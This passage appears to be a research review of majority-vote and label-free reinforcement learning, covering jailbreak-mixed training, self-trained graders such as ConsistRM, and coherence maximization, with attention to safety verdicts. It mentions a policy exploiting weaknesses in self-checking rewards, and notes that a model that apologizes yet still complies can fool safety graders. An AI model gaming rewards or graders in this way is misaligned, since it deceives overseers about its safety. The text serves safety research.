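Shafayat and colleagues used early stopping without changing the reward. They set aside 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems with true answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. This worked because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small sample was enough to show when to stop. Early stopping preserved most of the gain but did not correct any errors that training had already amplified.

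In safety training, the equivalent would be a small audit set labeled by experts. But a single stopping point might not suit every kind of harm. A policy could still be improving on weapons requests while its medical replies got worse, and an audit set with few medical items might not show this.

JURY-RL uses the majority vote only to propose an answer, which a program then tries to verify in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. If verification succeeds, the samples that gave that answer earn a reward. If the check is inconclusive, the majority answer earns no positive reward, and a fallback rule spreads a training signal over the other answers. Requiring a proof addresses the systematic errors that repairs based on the model's own samples can miss. This protection depends on translating the problem into Lean correctly, since a proof of a different statement doesn't verify the answer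 to the original problem.

He et al. tested a less strict check on Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but take only simple arithmetic to check. The researchers gave the model a list of checks to apply to its own solution and based the reward on its assessment.

Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the policy began to exploit weaknesses in the checking. They then recovered, and more than half remained correct. The share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising, and its final accuracy was well above that from training on an entropy reward. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned successfully with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt. A version already trained to follow instructions improved with both, from just over 60% to more than 80%.

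The model in training produced the verdicts in this experiment, but each verdict depended on arithmetic that the model could redo, so they were more than a count of popular answers. Some safety requirements could be checked in a similar way. For example, if the written policy requires a specific warning in a dosage reply, a grader can look for it. Deciding whether the reply is safe for the patient who reads it requires medical judgment, and no tool can verify that judgment the way Lean verifies a proof.

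## Refusals and harmful compliance under majority-vote training

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct safety experiment in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They trained chat models on a mix of math problems and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request. The reward came from a majority vote over each model's own answers, and a grader was used only to measure the results afterward.

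The five models were Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and Llama 3 with 8 billion. For every ten AMC problems, the researchers added six jailbreak prompts from one of three sets. JailbreakV-28k and WildJailbreak are general collections, while Llama Artifacts contains prompts that other researchers had tuned to jailbreak Llama-8B.

Training followed the method of Zuo and colleagues, with 64 votes per prompt and no KL penalty. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, classified the models' responses to held-out jailbreaks from the same set. The table shows the percentage it labeled harmful before and after training.

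| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 |
| Llama-1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 |
| Llama-3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama-8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 |

The rate fell in 13 of the 15 cases and rose in one. When the researchers trained the same models on mathematics alone, 14 of the 15 rates changed by six points or less, so most of the large falls probably came from training on jailbreaks. The exception was Llama-3B on WildJailbreak, where the rate fell from 35% to 5%, a larger fall than with jailbreaks in the training data. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* also reports that training on tasks with checkable answers can maintain or improve safety.

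Small changes in the table may be noise. The same untrained Llama-1B had a starting rate on Llama Artifacts of 18% in this experiment but 0% in the mathematics-only one. Qwen-1.5B's starting rate on that set was 82% in one experiment and 76% in the other, so its 12-point rise is only twice the difference between two measurements of the same untrained model. In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Khattar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) called the effect on this set "weak harmfulness amplification".

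### Does training reinforce whatever dominates?

Khattar and colleagues conclude that training reinforces whichever behavior, refusal or compliance, is already more common in the model's responses to the added prompts.

In 12 of the 15 cases, most responses were harmless from the start, and the harmful rate then fell or stayed at 1%. These cases fit the conclusion, but they would also fit if training always favored refusals. Only the three cases that started above 50% harmful can distinguish the two explanations, and their results are mixed. Qwen-1.5B became more harmful, as the conclusion predicts. Llama-8B hardly changed, and Qwen-0.5B went from 74% harmful to 0%.

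Qwen-0.5B could average 74% harmful responses and still usually refuse some prompts. If a fraction f of the prompts drew mostly harmful answers, the average could be at most f + 0.5(1 − f), so f must be at least 0.48 for the average to reach 0.74. If training had only strengthened the more common behavior on each prompt, at least 48% of the responses would have ended up harmful. Something else must have favored refusals.

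### How a minority of refusals can win

The way the program extracted labels probably explains why refusals grew more strongly than harmful compliance did, as Khattar and colleagues argue. A mathematics answer ends in a number that the program can compare with others, but for answers to jailbreaks the program used the final token as the label. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, such as with an apology, while harmful answers end in many different ways. This difference could also change which side wins the vote, although the researchers do not make that argument.

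Suppose 47 of 64 answers to a jailbreak are harmful and 17 are refusals, which is close to Qwen-0.5B's starting rate. Twelve of the refusals share an ending, while the most common ending among the harmful answers appears eight times. The refusal ending therefore wins with less than a fifth of the votes. Those 12 refusals receive a reward of 1, all 47 harmful answers receive 0, and training then amplifies the refusal ending.

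More generally, let h be the share of answers that are harmful. Let g_R be the fraction of refusals that have the most common refusal ending, and g_H the fraction of harmful answers that have the most common harmful ending. With many samples, the refusal ending wins if

$$\frac{g_R}{g_H} > \frac{h}{1-h}$$

In the example, the left side is about 4.1. The right side is 2.8 when 74% of answers are harmful, 4.6 at 82% and 9 at 90%. With the same pattern of endings, refusals would win the vote at Qwen-0.5B's starting rate but lose at the starting rates of Qwen-1.5B and Llama-8B. When a harmful ending wins, training rewards few of the harmful answers (8 of 47 in the example), so the push toward compliance is weak. That would explain why Qwen-1.5B's rate rose only modestly and Llama-8B's barely moved. This explanation is an inference made after the three results were known. The vote counts are invented,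 and the real pattern of endings probably differs between models.

*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that refusals are more uniform than harmful responses. Shen and colleagues gave 1,000 jailbreaks to four Qwen and Llama models and measured the average entropy per token in the responses. Safe refusals had lower entropy in all four models. For Llama-3.2-3B, which Khattar and colleagues also used, the averages were 0.67 for safe responses and 1.16 for harmful ones. Predictable tokens make repeated endings more likely, but Shen and colleagues did not count repeated endings.

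Khattar and colleagues also tried another extraction rule that used a number as the label if the answer contained one and left the label blank if it did not. In preliminary tests, this sometimes reduced harmful responses more, though not consistently across models and jailbreak sets, possibly because refusals rarely contain numbers, while harmful instructions often include quantities or numbered steps. The table shows three rules applied to the same 64 invented answers, assuming that 35 of the harmful ones contain varied numbers.

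| Grouping rule | Winning label | Refusals rewarded | Harmful answers rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token | One refusal ending (12 votes) | 12 of 17 | 0 of 47 |
| Number, or blank if there is none | Blank (29 votes) | 17 of 17 | 12 of 47 |
| Refusal or compliance | Compliance (47 votes) | 0 of 17 | 47 of 47 |

The first two rules train the model to refuse. Only the third rewards the dominant behavior, and it trains the model to comply.

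In another test, the researchers gave no reward when the winning label was not a number. With Qwen-0.5B and JailbreakV-28k, this removed both the fall in harmful responses and the loss of mathematics accuracy. This is good evidence that the votes on jailbreaks caused both effects, at least for that model. But prompts designed to exploit the training could get past this filter and make some models much more harmful.

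### The loss of mathematics accuracy

Adding jailbreaks reduced the benefit of training on mathematics in every case. The table gives accuracy on AMC, in percent.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on AMC only | With JailbreakV-28k | With WildJailbreak | With Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 10.7 | 13.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 24.0 | 37.7 | 35.0 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| Llama-1B | 6.2 | 10.8 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
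| Llama-3B | 22.0 | 31.5 | 18.1 | 20.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama-8B | 6.5 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 0.0 |

Khattar and colleagues call the difference from AMC-only training a "reasoning tax". Both Qwen models were still more accurate than before training, but the Llama models were less accurate than before training in eight of nine cases.

Part of the difference may come from training on about 12% fewer mathematics prompts than in the AMC-only runs. The researchers trained for 350 steps instead of 250 to make up for the added jailbreak prompts, but with six jailbreaks for every ten mathematics problems, matching the AMC-only runs would have taken 400 steps. The shortfall cannot explain why some models became worse than they were before any training.

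The training logs contain a better explanation. Llama-8B often opened its solutions with nearly the same words whatever the problem, and Llama-1B trained with WildJailbreak often answered 0. This resembles the collapse in mathematics training, where a model gave one answer to everything. AMC has about 83 problems, so a model that always solved the same one and no others would have an accuracy of 1.2%.

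With Llama Artifacts, Llama-8B's accuracy fell to zero while 88% of its responses to jailbreaks remained harmful. This is a counterexample to the researchers' suggestion that models reason less well as they become safer. Shen and colleagues also found that training a model to refuse need not damage its mathematics. They rewarded low-entropy responses to unlabeled safety prompts and used a KL penalty of 0.001. After training, Llama-3.1-8B resisted 99.1% of jailbreaks, up from 84.3%, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 49.0% to 51.2%. With a penalty ten times weaker, resistance reached 99.7%, but scores fell by 5.6 points on a general reasoning test and 3.7 points on a coding test. The lack of a KL penalty may therefore have contributed to the losses in Khattar and colleagues' runs, but they used a different reward and did not test a penalty.

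### Adding ordinary instructions

The researchers also replaced the jailbreaks with 50 harmless prompts from UltraFeedback, an instruction dataset. The harmful rate on JailbreakV-28k then rose in all five models, by between 2 points (Llama-8B) and 16 points (Llama-3B, from 4% to 20%). Mathematics accuracy was again lower than after AMC-only training, by 0.4 to 14.6 points.

Khattar and colleagues argue that training rewarded the models for following instructions better, which made them comply with harmful requests too. But the reward depends only on whether answers have the same label. On a harmless instruction, the losing answers are probably as compliant as the winning ones, so the vote does not directly favor compliance. Harmful compliance may instead have risen as a side effect of further training. Khattar and colleagues cite earlier research that found fine-tuning on harmless instructions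 can weaken a model's refusals.

### How grouping decides which view prevails

The majority answer depends on which answers the program counts as the same. Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, tested this in mathematics by giving a model the same AMC problems with either free-form answers or four options, and keeping the training procedure the same. Accuracy rose steadily with free-form answers, but with four options it rose at first and then collapsed.

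The "Lucky Hit" effect depends on wrong answers being scattered, but on four-option multiple-choice questions many of them coincide. Fan and colleagues measured the effect by subtracting label accuracy from reward accuracy. The difference was clearly positive for free-form answers and almost zero for multiple choice.

In both experiments, the more varied kind of answer was at a disadvantage. This helps when the varied answers are wrong or harmful, but it could also work against good ones. Nobody has tested this, but if a chatbot's careful replies about a dosage each contain different warnings, while its careless replies all end with the same reassurance, a vote on endings would favor the careless replies.

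A safety grader that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" avoids the problem of scattered endings, but the problem can recur if the grader also names a type of harm. Suppose a grader judges a medical reply 25 times and returns "safe" 10 times, "unsafe: missing warning" six times, "unsafe: wrong dose" five times and "unsafe: needs a doctor" four times. "Safe" wins with 10 votes if the program counts complete verdicts, but "unsafe" wins by 15 to 10 if it counts only the first word.

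Free-text answers can also be grouped by meaning. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, sampled 64 answers per input and used a small language model to turn each one into a vector representing its meaning. They kept the largest cluster of similar answers, then trained the model to prefer the answer closest to the rest of the cluster over the one furthest away. This improved most results in translation and summarization, but they did not test it on safety. For jailbreaks, the outcome would depend on how finely the clustering divides answers. If all harmful answers formed one cluster, they could outvote the refusals, but if answers describing different harmful methods formed separate clusters, the refusals might win.

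Fan and colleagues instead avoided grouping by having a separate medical grader score every step of a model's reasoning and using the lowest score as the reward. Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on four sets of medical multiple-choice questions rose from 63.5% to 74.0%, compared with 67.1% after majority-vote training. Because the reward depends on the grader, the grader's errors can replace those of the vote.

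### How far to trust the harm rates

All five models are small, and the harm rates depend on a single automated grader, Llama Guard 3. Khattar and colleagues do not report checking it against human labels on their models' responses. A constant bias would affect the rates before and after training alike, but the bias may not be constant, because training changes how models write. Many safety graders favor responses that contain an apology, so a model that learned to apologize and still comply might look safer than it was.

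Other studies show that results can depend on the choice of grader. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, compared two safety graders on more than five million responses. The share of responses the graders judged harmful differed by up to 24% for some models, even though all the models derived from the same one. They recommend having people check about 100 responses for each new defense tested. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Llama Guard 3 counted 89.3% of a modified Qwen2.5-1.5B model's responses as refusals, while another grader counted 96.7%. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3's results also varied by language. It flagged fewer than 10% of misinformation prompts in Igbo, compared with more than 30% to 50% in many other languages.

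A low harm rate also does not show that a model is refusing appropriately. Llama-1B reached 0% on Llama Artifacts while solving almost no mathematics problems, so some of its harmless responses may have been meaningless text. Qwen-0.5B's 0% is clearer evidence because the model solved more problems than before training. Beyer and colleagues recommend testing for refusals of harmless requests whenever researchers measure safety. Khattar and colleagues tested the trained models on only one kind of harmless prompt, mathematics problems, so a model that had also begun to refuse ordinary medical questions would have received the same safety score.

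## Training a grader on its own majority verdicts

In Khattar and colleagues' experiment, the models voted on their own answers and a grader only measured the results. A developer can instead train the grader on the majority of its own verdicts. The responses it compares stay the same during training, and only the grader changes. Its errors reach a policy if the developer later uses the trained grader to supply rewards. The published experiments mostly concern general preferences, not safety verdicts.

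### The plain version

Suppose a grader compares two replies to the dosage question, a short one that leaves out the warning and a full one that includes it. One training step works like this:

1. The program samples eight critiques from the grader. Each critique discusses both replies and ends with a verdict.
2. The program counts the verdicts. If five prefer the short reply and three prefer the full one, the label is "short".
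3. The five critiques that match the label earn 1, and the other three earn 0.
4. The program subtracts the group's average, 0.625, which leaves +0.375 for the five and −0.625 for the three. It then makes the five critiques a little more probable and the three a little less.

The update applies to the whole critique, so the grader also becomes more likely to repeat the reasons given for the majority verdict. If the five critiques praised the short reply for being brief, the grader may give more weight to brevity on other pairs.

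The grader has only two possible verdicts, so the earlier equation for a model that votes on its own yes-or-no answers applies. Training therefore tends to strengthen whichever preference the grader starts with.

This training can build the effect of a majority vote into the grader's single verdicts. If training raised the grader's preference for the short reply from 60% to 95%, a single verdict would give that reply an average reward advantage of 0.9, which is more than it gets from a majority vote of 25 verdicts from the untrained grader. The developer would also lose most of the information about the original 60/40 split, which a soft label could have recorded.

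Plain voting has no effect on a pair when all eight verdicts agree, because every critique earns the same reward. This could be common for some graders. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small graders scored each response three times, and their scores were identical 97.3% and 92.3% of the time. Training usually produces more disagreement, because the program samples written critiques at a high temperature. But if the grader always gets a pair wrong, it can improve on that pair only through what it learns from others.

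### How ConsistRM sets the label and the reward

ConsistRM, which Liang and colleagues at Baidu published in April 2026, adds a memory of past labels to the vote. Let yⱼ be +1 if critique j prefers the short reply and −1 if it prefers the full one. With K critiques, eight in their experiments, the current vote is

$$s_{\text{now}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} y_j$$

The program also averages the labels that the same pair received earlier in training, starting with one from the untrained grader. If s_past is that average, the new label is

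$$\hat{y} = \operatorname{sgn}\left(s_{\text{now}} + s_{\text{past}}\right)$$

The function sgn returns +1 if the sum is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. For example, if three current verdicts prefer the short reply and five prefer the full one, s_now = −0.25. If the pair's earlier labels average 0.5, the sum is 0.25, so the label is "short" even though most current verdicts prefer the full reply.

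A label of 0 means abstention, and every valid critique earns 0. For any other label, a valid critique earns 1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it does not. A critique in the wrong format earns −5 regardless of the label.

Liang and colleagues give a critique an extra 0.1 reward if its verdict matches the label and it ranks near the top for similarity to the other critiques. A separate model turns each critique into a vector representing its meaning, and the program uses these vectors to rank the critiques. With Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on two benchmarks was 66.7% without the bonus and 68.2% with it. Accuracy fell to 65.8% when they also rewarded the less similar half of the critiques.

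A bonus of 0.1 can affect training as much as the full reward for a matching verdict. Suppose all eight verdicts match the label and four critiques earn the bonus, so the rewards are 1.1 and 1.0. The training algorithm, GRPO, normally subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, which turns these rewards into +1 and −1. Without the bonus, four matching and four contradicting verdicts would give the same values. Training can therefore strongly favor uniform critiques on pairs where plain voting would give no training signal. In safety grading, this could penalize a critique that mentions a missing warning when the others don't, even if its verdict matches theirs, though nobody has tested this.

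### Results on general preferences

Liang and colleagues trained graders on HelpSteer3, a general preference dataset, and tested them on five benchmarks. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy in percent. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness across 49 kinds of task. JudgeBench counts a verdict as correct only if the grader reaches it with the responses in both orders.

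| Training | RewardBench | RMB | JudgeBench | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 78.8 | 54.3 | 70.9 |
| Plain majority vote | 85.3 | 74.2 | 56.8 | 71.7 |
| Human labels | 85.4 | 78.2 | 55.4 | 72.5 |
| ConsistRM | 85.6 | 79.1 | 56.9 | 73.5 |
| ConsistRM without past labels | 84.3 | 74.2 | 54.8 | 70.4 |
| ConsistRM without the current vote | 85.5 | 76.7 | 56.7 | 72.3 |

Plain voting raised the average by 0.8 points but lowered the RMB score by 4.6. ConsistRM without past labels, which also took its labels only from current votes, had the same low RMB score. That makes chance a less likely explanation for the drop, although plain voting lowered Qwen3-4B's RMB score by only 0.8 points. Liang and colleagues attribute the small overall gain from plain voting to growing bias in the labels late in training.

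The RMB score combines harmlessness with helpfulness, so its fall does not show that the grader became worse at judging harm. Plain voting raised the score on RewardBench, which also includes safety, by 3.7 points. Liang and colleagues do not report separate safety results for either benchmark, even in their appendix.

ConsistRM beat training on human labels by 1.0 to 1.6 points on all four models tested. The comparison is slightly uneven because the human-label runs did not use the bonus for similar critiques. Without that bonus, ConsistRM scored 72.2 on Qwen3-8B, slightly below training on human labels.

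Liang and colleagues also used human labels to filter ConsistRM's training data. They removed every pair on which all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label, which left 12,098 pairs for Qwen3-8B. A developer without labels could not apply this filter, and removing every unanimous pair instead would also remove those that the grader always gets wrong.

### What the memory does to a leaning

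The rule for combining current and past verdicts makes early labels hard to overturn. Liang and colleagues do not analyze this effect, but it follows from their formula. If every past label for the dosage pair is "short", then s_past is 1.

| Current verdicts | s_now | Sum | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 short, 0 full | 1 | 2 | Short |
| 4 short, 4 full | 0 | 1 | Short |
| 1 short, 7 full | −0.75 | 0.25 | Short |
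| 0 short, 8 full | −1 | 0 | None |

Even if all eight critiques reverse the grader's old verdict, the result is only an abstention. If seven reverse it and prefer the full reply, those seven earn −1 and the one that still prefers the short reply earns 1, so training pushes the grader back toward its old verdict.

This result uses the plain average in the paper's algorithm. Its equation instead divides by one less than the number of labels, which would make s_past larger than 1 and let the old label remain even after a unanimous reversal.

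The program stores abstentions too. After k labels of "short" and one abstention, s_past is k/(k+1). If the next vote is also unanimous for the full reply, the sum is

$$-1 + \frac{k}{k+1} = -\frac{1}{k+1}$$

This is negative, so the label changes to "full". Two unanimous reversals in a row are therefore enough to change a label, however long its history.

Unanimity is hard to reach, however. Suppose "full" is the right verdict and the grader has learned from other pairs to give it 90% of the time. All eight verdicts will be "full" only 43% of the time, so a pair with a history of "short" labels will still be labeled "short" on the other 57% of visits. Training made four passes over the data, so each pair had few chances to have its label corrected.

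The memory can also preserve an error that arose by chance. If the grader is right 60% of the time and the first label comes from eight verdicts, that label will be wrong about 17% of the time. Under plain voting, the next vote is a new draw and would probably correct the mistake. With the memory, if the grader has not changed, the next vote has only a 1.7% chance of producing even an abstention. The memory does not account for how close a past vote was, so a five-to-three win counts as much as an eight-to-zero win.

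The same persistence protects labels that start out right. Plain voting can deteriorate because changes in the grader also change the labels it trains on, and the memory slows this loop. In the test without the current vote, each pair keeps its initial label throughout training under the formula. The grader still scored 72.3, which suggests that stable labels explain much of ConsistRM's gain. Shafayat and colleagues similarly found in mathematics that fixed labels prevented collapse.

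Some wrong labels changed during training despite the memory. Liang and colleagues report that the labels' accuracy rose from 80.25% at the start of training to 91.5% after 320 steps, though some of this rise may have come from wrong labels turning into abstentions, since the paper does not say how the accuracy figure counts them. The grader's verdicts also still varied somewhat. When the researchers sampled the trained Qwen3-4B at a high temperature, its accuracy kept improving as the number of votes increased from 1 to 16.

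The remaining wrong labels did little harm on average. Removing them and retraining changed the average score only from 73.5 to 73.3. This fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that unrelated errors tend to cancel out, but a safety grader's errors may well be related.

### Why a swap of order does not reveal a bias about content

ConsistRM made Qwen3-4B less sensitive to the order of the responses. Before training, the model judged 78.6% of RewardBench pairs correctly, but only 69.7% correctly in both orders. After ConsistRM, the figures rose to 80.3% and 74.2%, and the gap shrank from 8.9 points to 6.1. Training on human labels reduced the gap only to 8.6 points. The smaller gap after ConsistRM is an improvement because a grader whose verdict changes with the order must be wrong in one of the two orders.

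A simple model shows why this gain says nothing about other biases. Let c be the grader's preference for the short reply based on content, and let o be its preference for whichever reply comes first. The grader chooses the short reply if

$$c + o > 0 \ \text{(short reply first)}, \qquad c - o > 0 \ \text{(short reply second)}$$

The two verdicts agree whenever c is larger than o in absolute value. Training can make them agree by shrinking o, which reduces position bias, or by strengthening c, whatever its source. If c reflects an unjustified preference for brevity or for a false apology, strengthening that bias also makes the verdicts more consistent across orders.

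*Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that a bias made a grader more consistent. Without any added cue, a code grader's verdicts were consistent only 50% to 66% of the time, depending on the task. Adding a sentiment cue raised this to 80% to 86%, probably because the grader was following the cue instead of assessing the code.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) measured consistency and accuracy separately. A grader compared pairs of arguments in both orders, and the researchers counted a pair as resolved only if the same argument won both times. A grader with 4 billion parameters left 33.5% of pairs unresolved and one with 31 billion left 10.7%, but their accuracy on resolved pairs differed little. The smaller grader shared its parameters with a policy in training. On the pairs it resolved both before and after that training, it chose the argument people preferred about as often each time.

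Some methods directly reward a grader for giving the same verdict in both orders. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026), each verdict earns 1 if it is right or −1 if it is wrong, plus λ if it matches the verdict in the opposite order or minus λ if it does not. Two matching wrong verdicts average −1 + λ, while one right and one wrong verdict average −λ, so being wrong in both orders earns more than being right in only one if λ is above ½. Being right in both orders still earns the most, but only because the method has true labels. Without them, the reward would depend only on agreement.

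*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also trains a grader to be consistent, but uses existing records of judgments instead of the grader's own votes. Its "debiasing" covers cues such as order, length, formatting and which model wrote a response, but not a mistaken standard for what is safe.

### Comparing successive or parallel graders

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, compare a grader with its own previous version. One model writes five responses to each prompt and ranks them by how much more probable training has made each one. The previous version ranks the same responses. If C is the fraction of response pairs that both versions put in the same order, averaged over all prompts, the training loss is

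$$C\,L(\text{best} \succ \text{worst}) + (1-C)\,L(\text{worst} \succ \text{best})$$

where L is the loss for learning the preference in parentheses. This amounts to a soft label. With C at 0.9, the model learns that the top response is better with 90% confidence instead of certainty. On five question-answering tests, Llama-3 averaged 80.2% before this training and 82.7% after five rounds, compared with 68.6% when it learned from its own rankings as hard labels.

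In the first two comparisons between successive versions, C was 0.73 and 0.92 with CREAM, versus 0.39 and 0.46 without it. But CREAM's rankings were right about which response was better at most about 70% of the time. If both versions share a bias, C is high and the biased ranking keeps almost its full weight. CREAM therefore mainly protects against preferences that change from round to round, whereas ConsistRM keeps a history of hard labels for each pair. Wang and colleagues did not use majority voting or measure safety outcomes.

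Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compare two graders inside the same model. One gives a verdict when prompted, and the other is the preference implied by how training has changed the probability of each response. During ordinary self-rewarding training of Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on about half of the pairs. The researchers trained the two graders to agree and trained the model only on pairs where they did. Verdicts were more accurate where the graders agreed, so agreement between different methods can be evidence that a verdict is correct. The accuracy figures combine safety with chat and reasoning, so they do not show whether this holds for safety alone.

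### Vision-language graders without human labels

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, trained a grader for answers to questions about images. They used a majority vote to choose the better answer rather than the right verdict. For questions with short answers, the base model answered 16 times, and they paired the majority answer with a different one chosen at random. For descriptions, they paired the model's text with a copy into which it had inserted errors. The grader then compared each pair in both orders. They fine-tuned it on its critiques only if it preferred the majority answer or the original description both times, so this filter can't teach the grader a verdict it never reaches.

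After four rounds of training on its own majority answers, Llama-3.2-11B's average accuracy had risen from 38.3% to 53.8% on one benchmark and from 49.9% to 53.9% on another. Accuracy in the second benchmark's safety category changed little, from 31.7% before training to 28.9% after the first round and 32.9% after the fourth. Lin and colleagues explain that they did not generate any toxic or biased responses for training. A score below 50% on pairs may mean that the grader often preferred the less safe response, though invalid outputs could also lower it.

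A label-free grader doesn't have to use votes. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a reward model on comparisons mined from existing data and shows that the choice of comparisons determines what the model learns. Lin and colleagues explain their flat safety scores in a similar way.

### Missing measurements on safety verdicts

The labeling process for Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, resembles this kind of training. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the developers split their labeled data in half, trained a strict and a loose model on each half, and used them to relabel the other half by vote. Where the verdicts conflicted, the new label was "Controversial", which records disagreement that a plain majority vote would hide. But the models learned from existing safety labels, so any bias in those labels could pass into the new ones. Unlike a grader trained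 on its own majority verdicts, the final classifier does not learn from a live vote on its own outputs.

No published study appears to have trained a safety grader on its own majority verdicts and then compared its errors with trusted safety labels. It is therefore unknown whether such training makes a grader miss more unsafe replies or reject more safe ones, or whether accuracy falls on rare types of harm while rising on average. No one has measured how a policy changes when a grader trained this way supplies its safety rewards. Some of the data needed for a first answer exist, because Liang and colleagues tested their graders on the labeled safety pairs in RewardBench before and after training.

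## Which view a self-consistent grader settles on

Training a grader on its own majority verdicts tends to strengthen the view it already had of each item. Other label-free methods choose the labels for a whole dataset together, so that they are consistent with one another. Neither approach checks the labels against an outside standard, so the standard has to come from what the model learned earlier. The prompt may influence that standard less than a developer expects.

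### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization. The method takes unlabeled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and looks for a set of true-or-false labels with a high score:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_{i} \log P\bigl(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\bigr) - I(D)$$

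D is the set of labeled claims, and yᵢ is the label of claim xᵢ. The sum measures mutual predictability, which is high if the model assigns high probability to each label given all the other claims and their labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labeling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" true. The weight α was between 20 and 50.

The program can't try every possible set of labels because there are far too many, so it searches step by step. It starts with about eight randomly labeled claims. It then picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labeled claims, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes still keeps the change to avoid getting stuck, but less often as the search goes on. In one test, starting with only wrong labels lowered accuracy moderately, so the outcome depends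 more on the model than on the starting labels.

A majority vote decides each item's label separately, so the result can be the opposite of the most coherent set of labels. Suppose a grader might apply either a strict or a lenient standard to three dosage replies. All three are unsafe under the strict standard, and at most one is under the lenient standard. The table gives invented probabilities for each set of labels and the mutual predictability calculated from them.

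| Labels for the three replies | Probability | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|
| All unsafe | 26% | 0 |
| One unsafe, two safe (three ways) | 22% each | −0.31 |
| All safe | 8% | −3.97 |

Each reply is safe in two of the three mixed sets and in the all-safe set, so it has a 52% chance of a "safe" verdict. With enough votes on each reply, all three majority labels will be "safe", although that is the least probable set in the table. Coherence maximization would label all three "unsafe", because any two "unsafe" labels make the third certain. Those labels correct the majority vote if the strict standard is right, but at least two of them are wrong if the lenient standard is right.

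*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with an example in which mayonnaise on both burgers and fries is the most probable pair of choices, although mayonnaise is not the most popular sauce for either food.

Identical labels are often easy to predict, so the score also penalizes contradictions. When Wen and colleagues removed this penalty for pairs of responses, the search almost always ended with the same label on every claim. When a grader classifies replies one at a time, there are no obvious contradictions to penalize, because any mixture of "safe" and "unsafe" is logically possible. Coherence maximization may therefore suit comparisons between replies better than separate safety verdicts.

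### Results without human labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on labels from different sources. The table shows the models' percent accuracy at recognizing correct solutions to GSM8K problems, true answers in TruthfulQA (a set of questions about common misconceptions), and the more helpful and harmless of two responses in the Alpaca dataset.

| Source of the training labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
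|---|---|---|---|
| True labels (for Alpaca, one person's label per pair) | 78.1 | 92.0 | 65.5 |
| Majority of 10 GPT-4o labels | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| Coherence maximization | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |

Coherence maximization beat the majority vote on all three tasks, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voting, because the votes came from GPT-4o and the coherent labels came from the Llama models themselves. Coherence maximization also reached about 80% accuracy at guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, compared with an estimated 60% for human annotators.

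The researchers then trained a reward model and a chat assistant, both from Claude 4 Sonnet's base model. They used a faster version of the method to label which output in each of 5,000 pairs was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". The reward model trained on these labels averaged 79% on RewardBench, somewhat below one trained on Anthropic's high-quality human labels. Yet the assistants trained with the two reward models scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Those scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they would not reveal a bias that the two reward models shared.

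The results depend on the model. In June 2025, Anthropic described an earlier version of the work that used Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that version, the reward model trained without human labels beat the human-supervised one.

A simpler method can achieve much of the gain. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues repeatedly prompted a model with examples it had labeled itself, after removing contradictions. This closed 83% to 100% of the accuracy gap between using no examples and using many with true labels. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label did almost as well as examples with true labels. The model evidently rated some responses as better than others before it received any information about the right answers.

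Shrivastava and colleagues also found problems with the original experiments. On TruthfulQA, the contradiction rule used the true labels to decide which answers had to share a label, so one obviously false answer could reveal the labels of the others. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, the labels' accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. When they enlarged the training set from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, true labels improved accuracy by about 10 points. Their simpler label-free methods gained less, and some collapsed. They did not test coherence maximization at that size.

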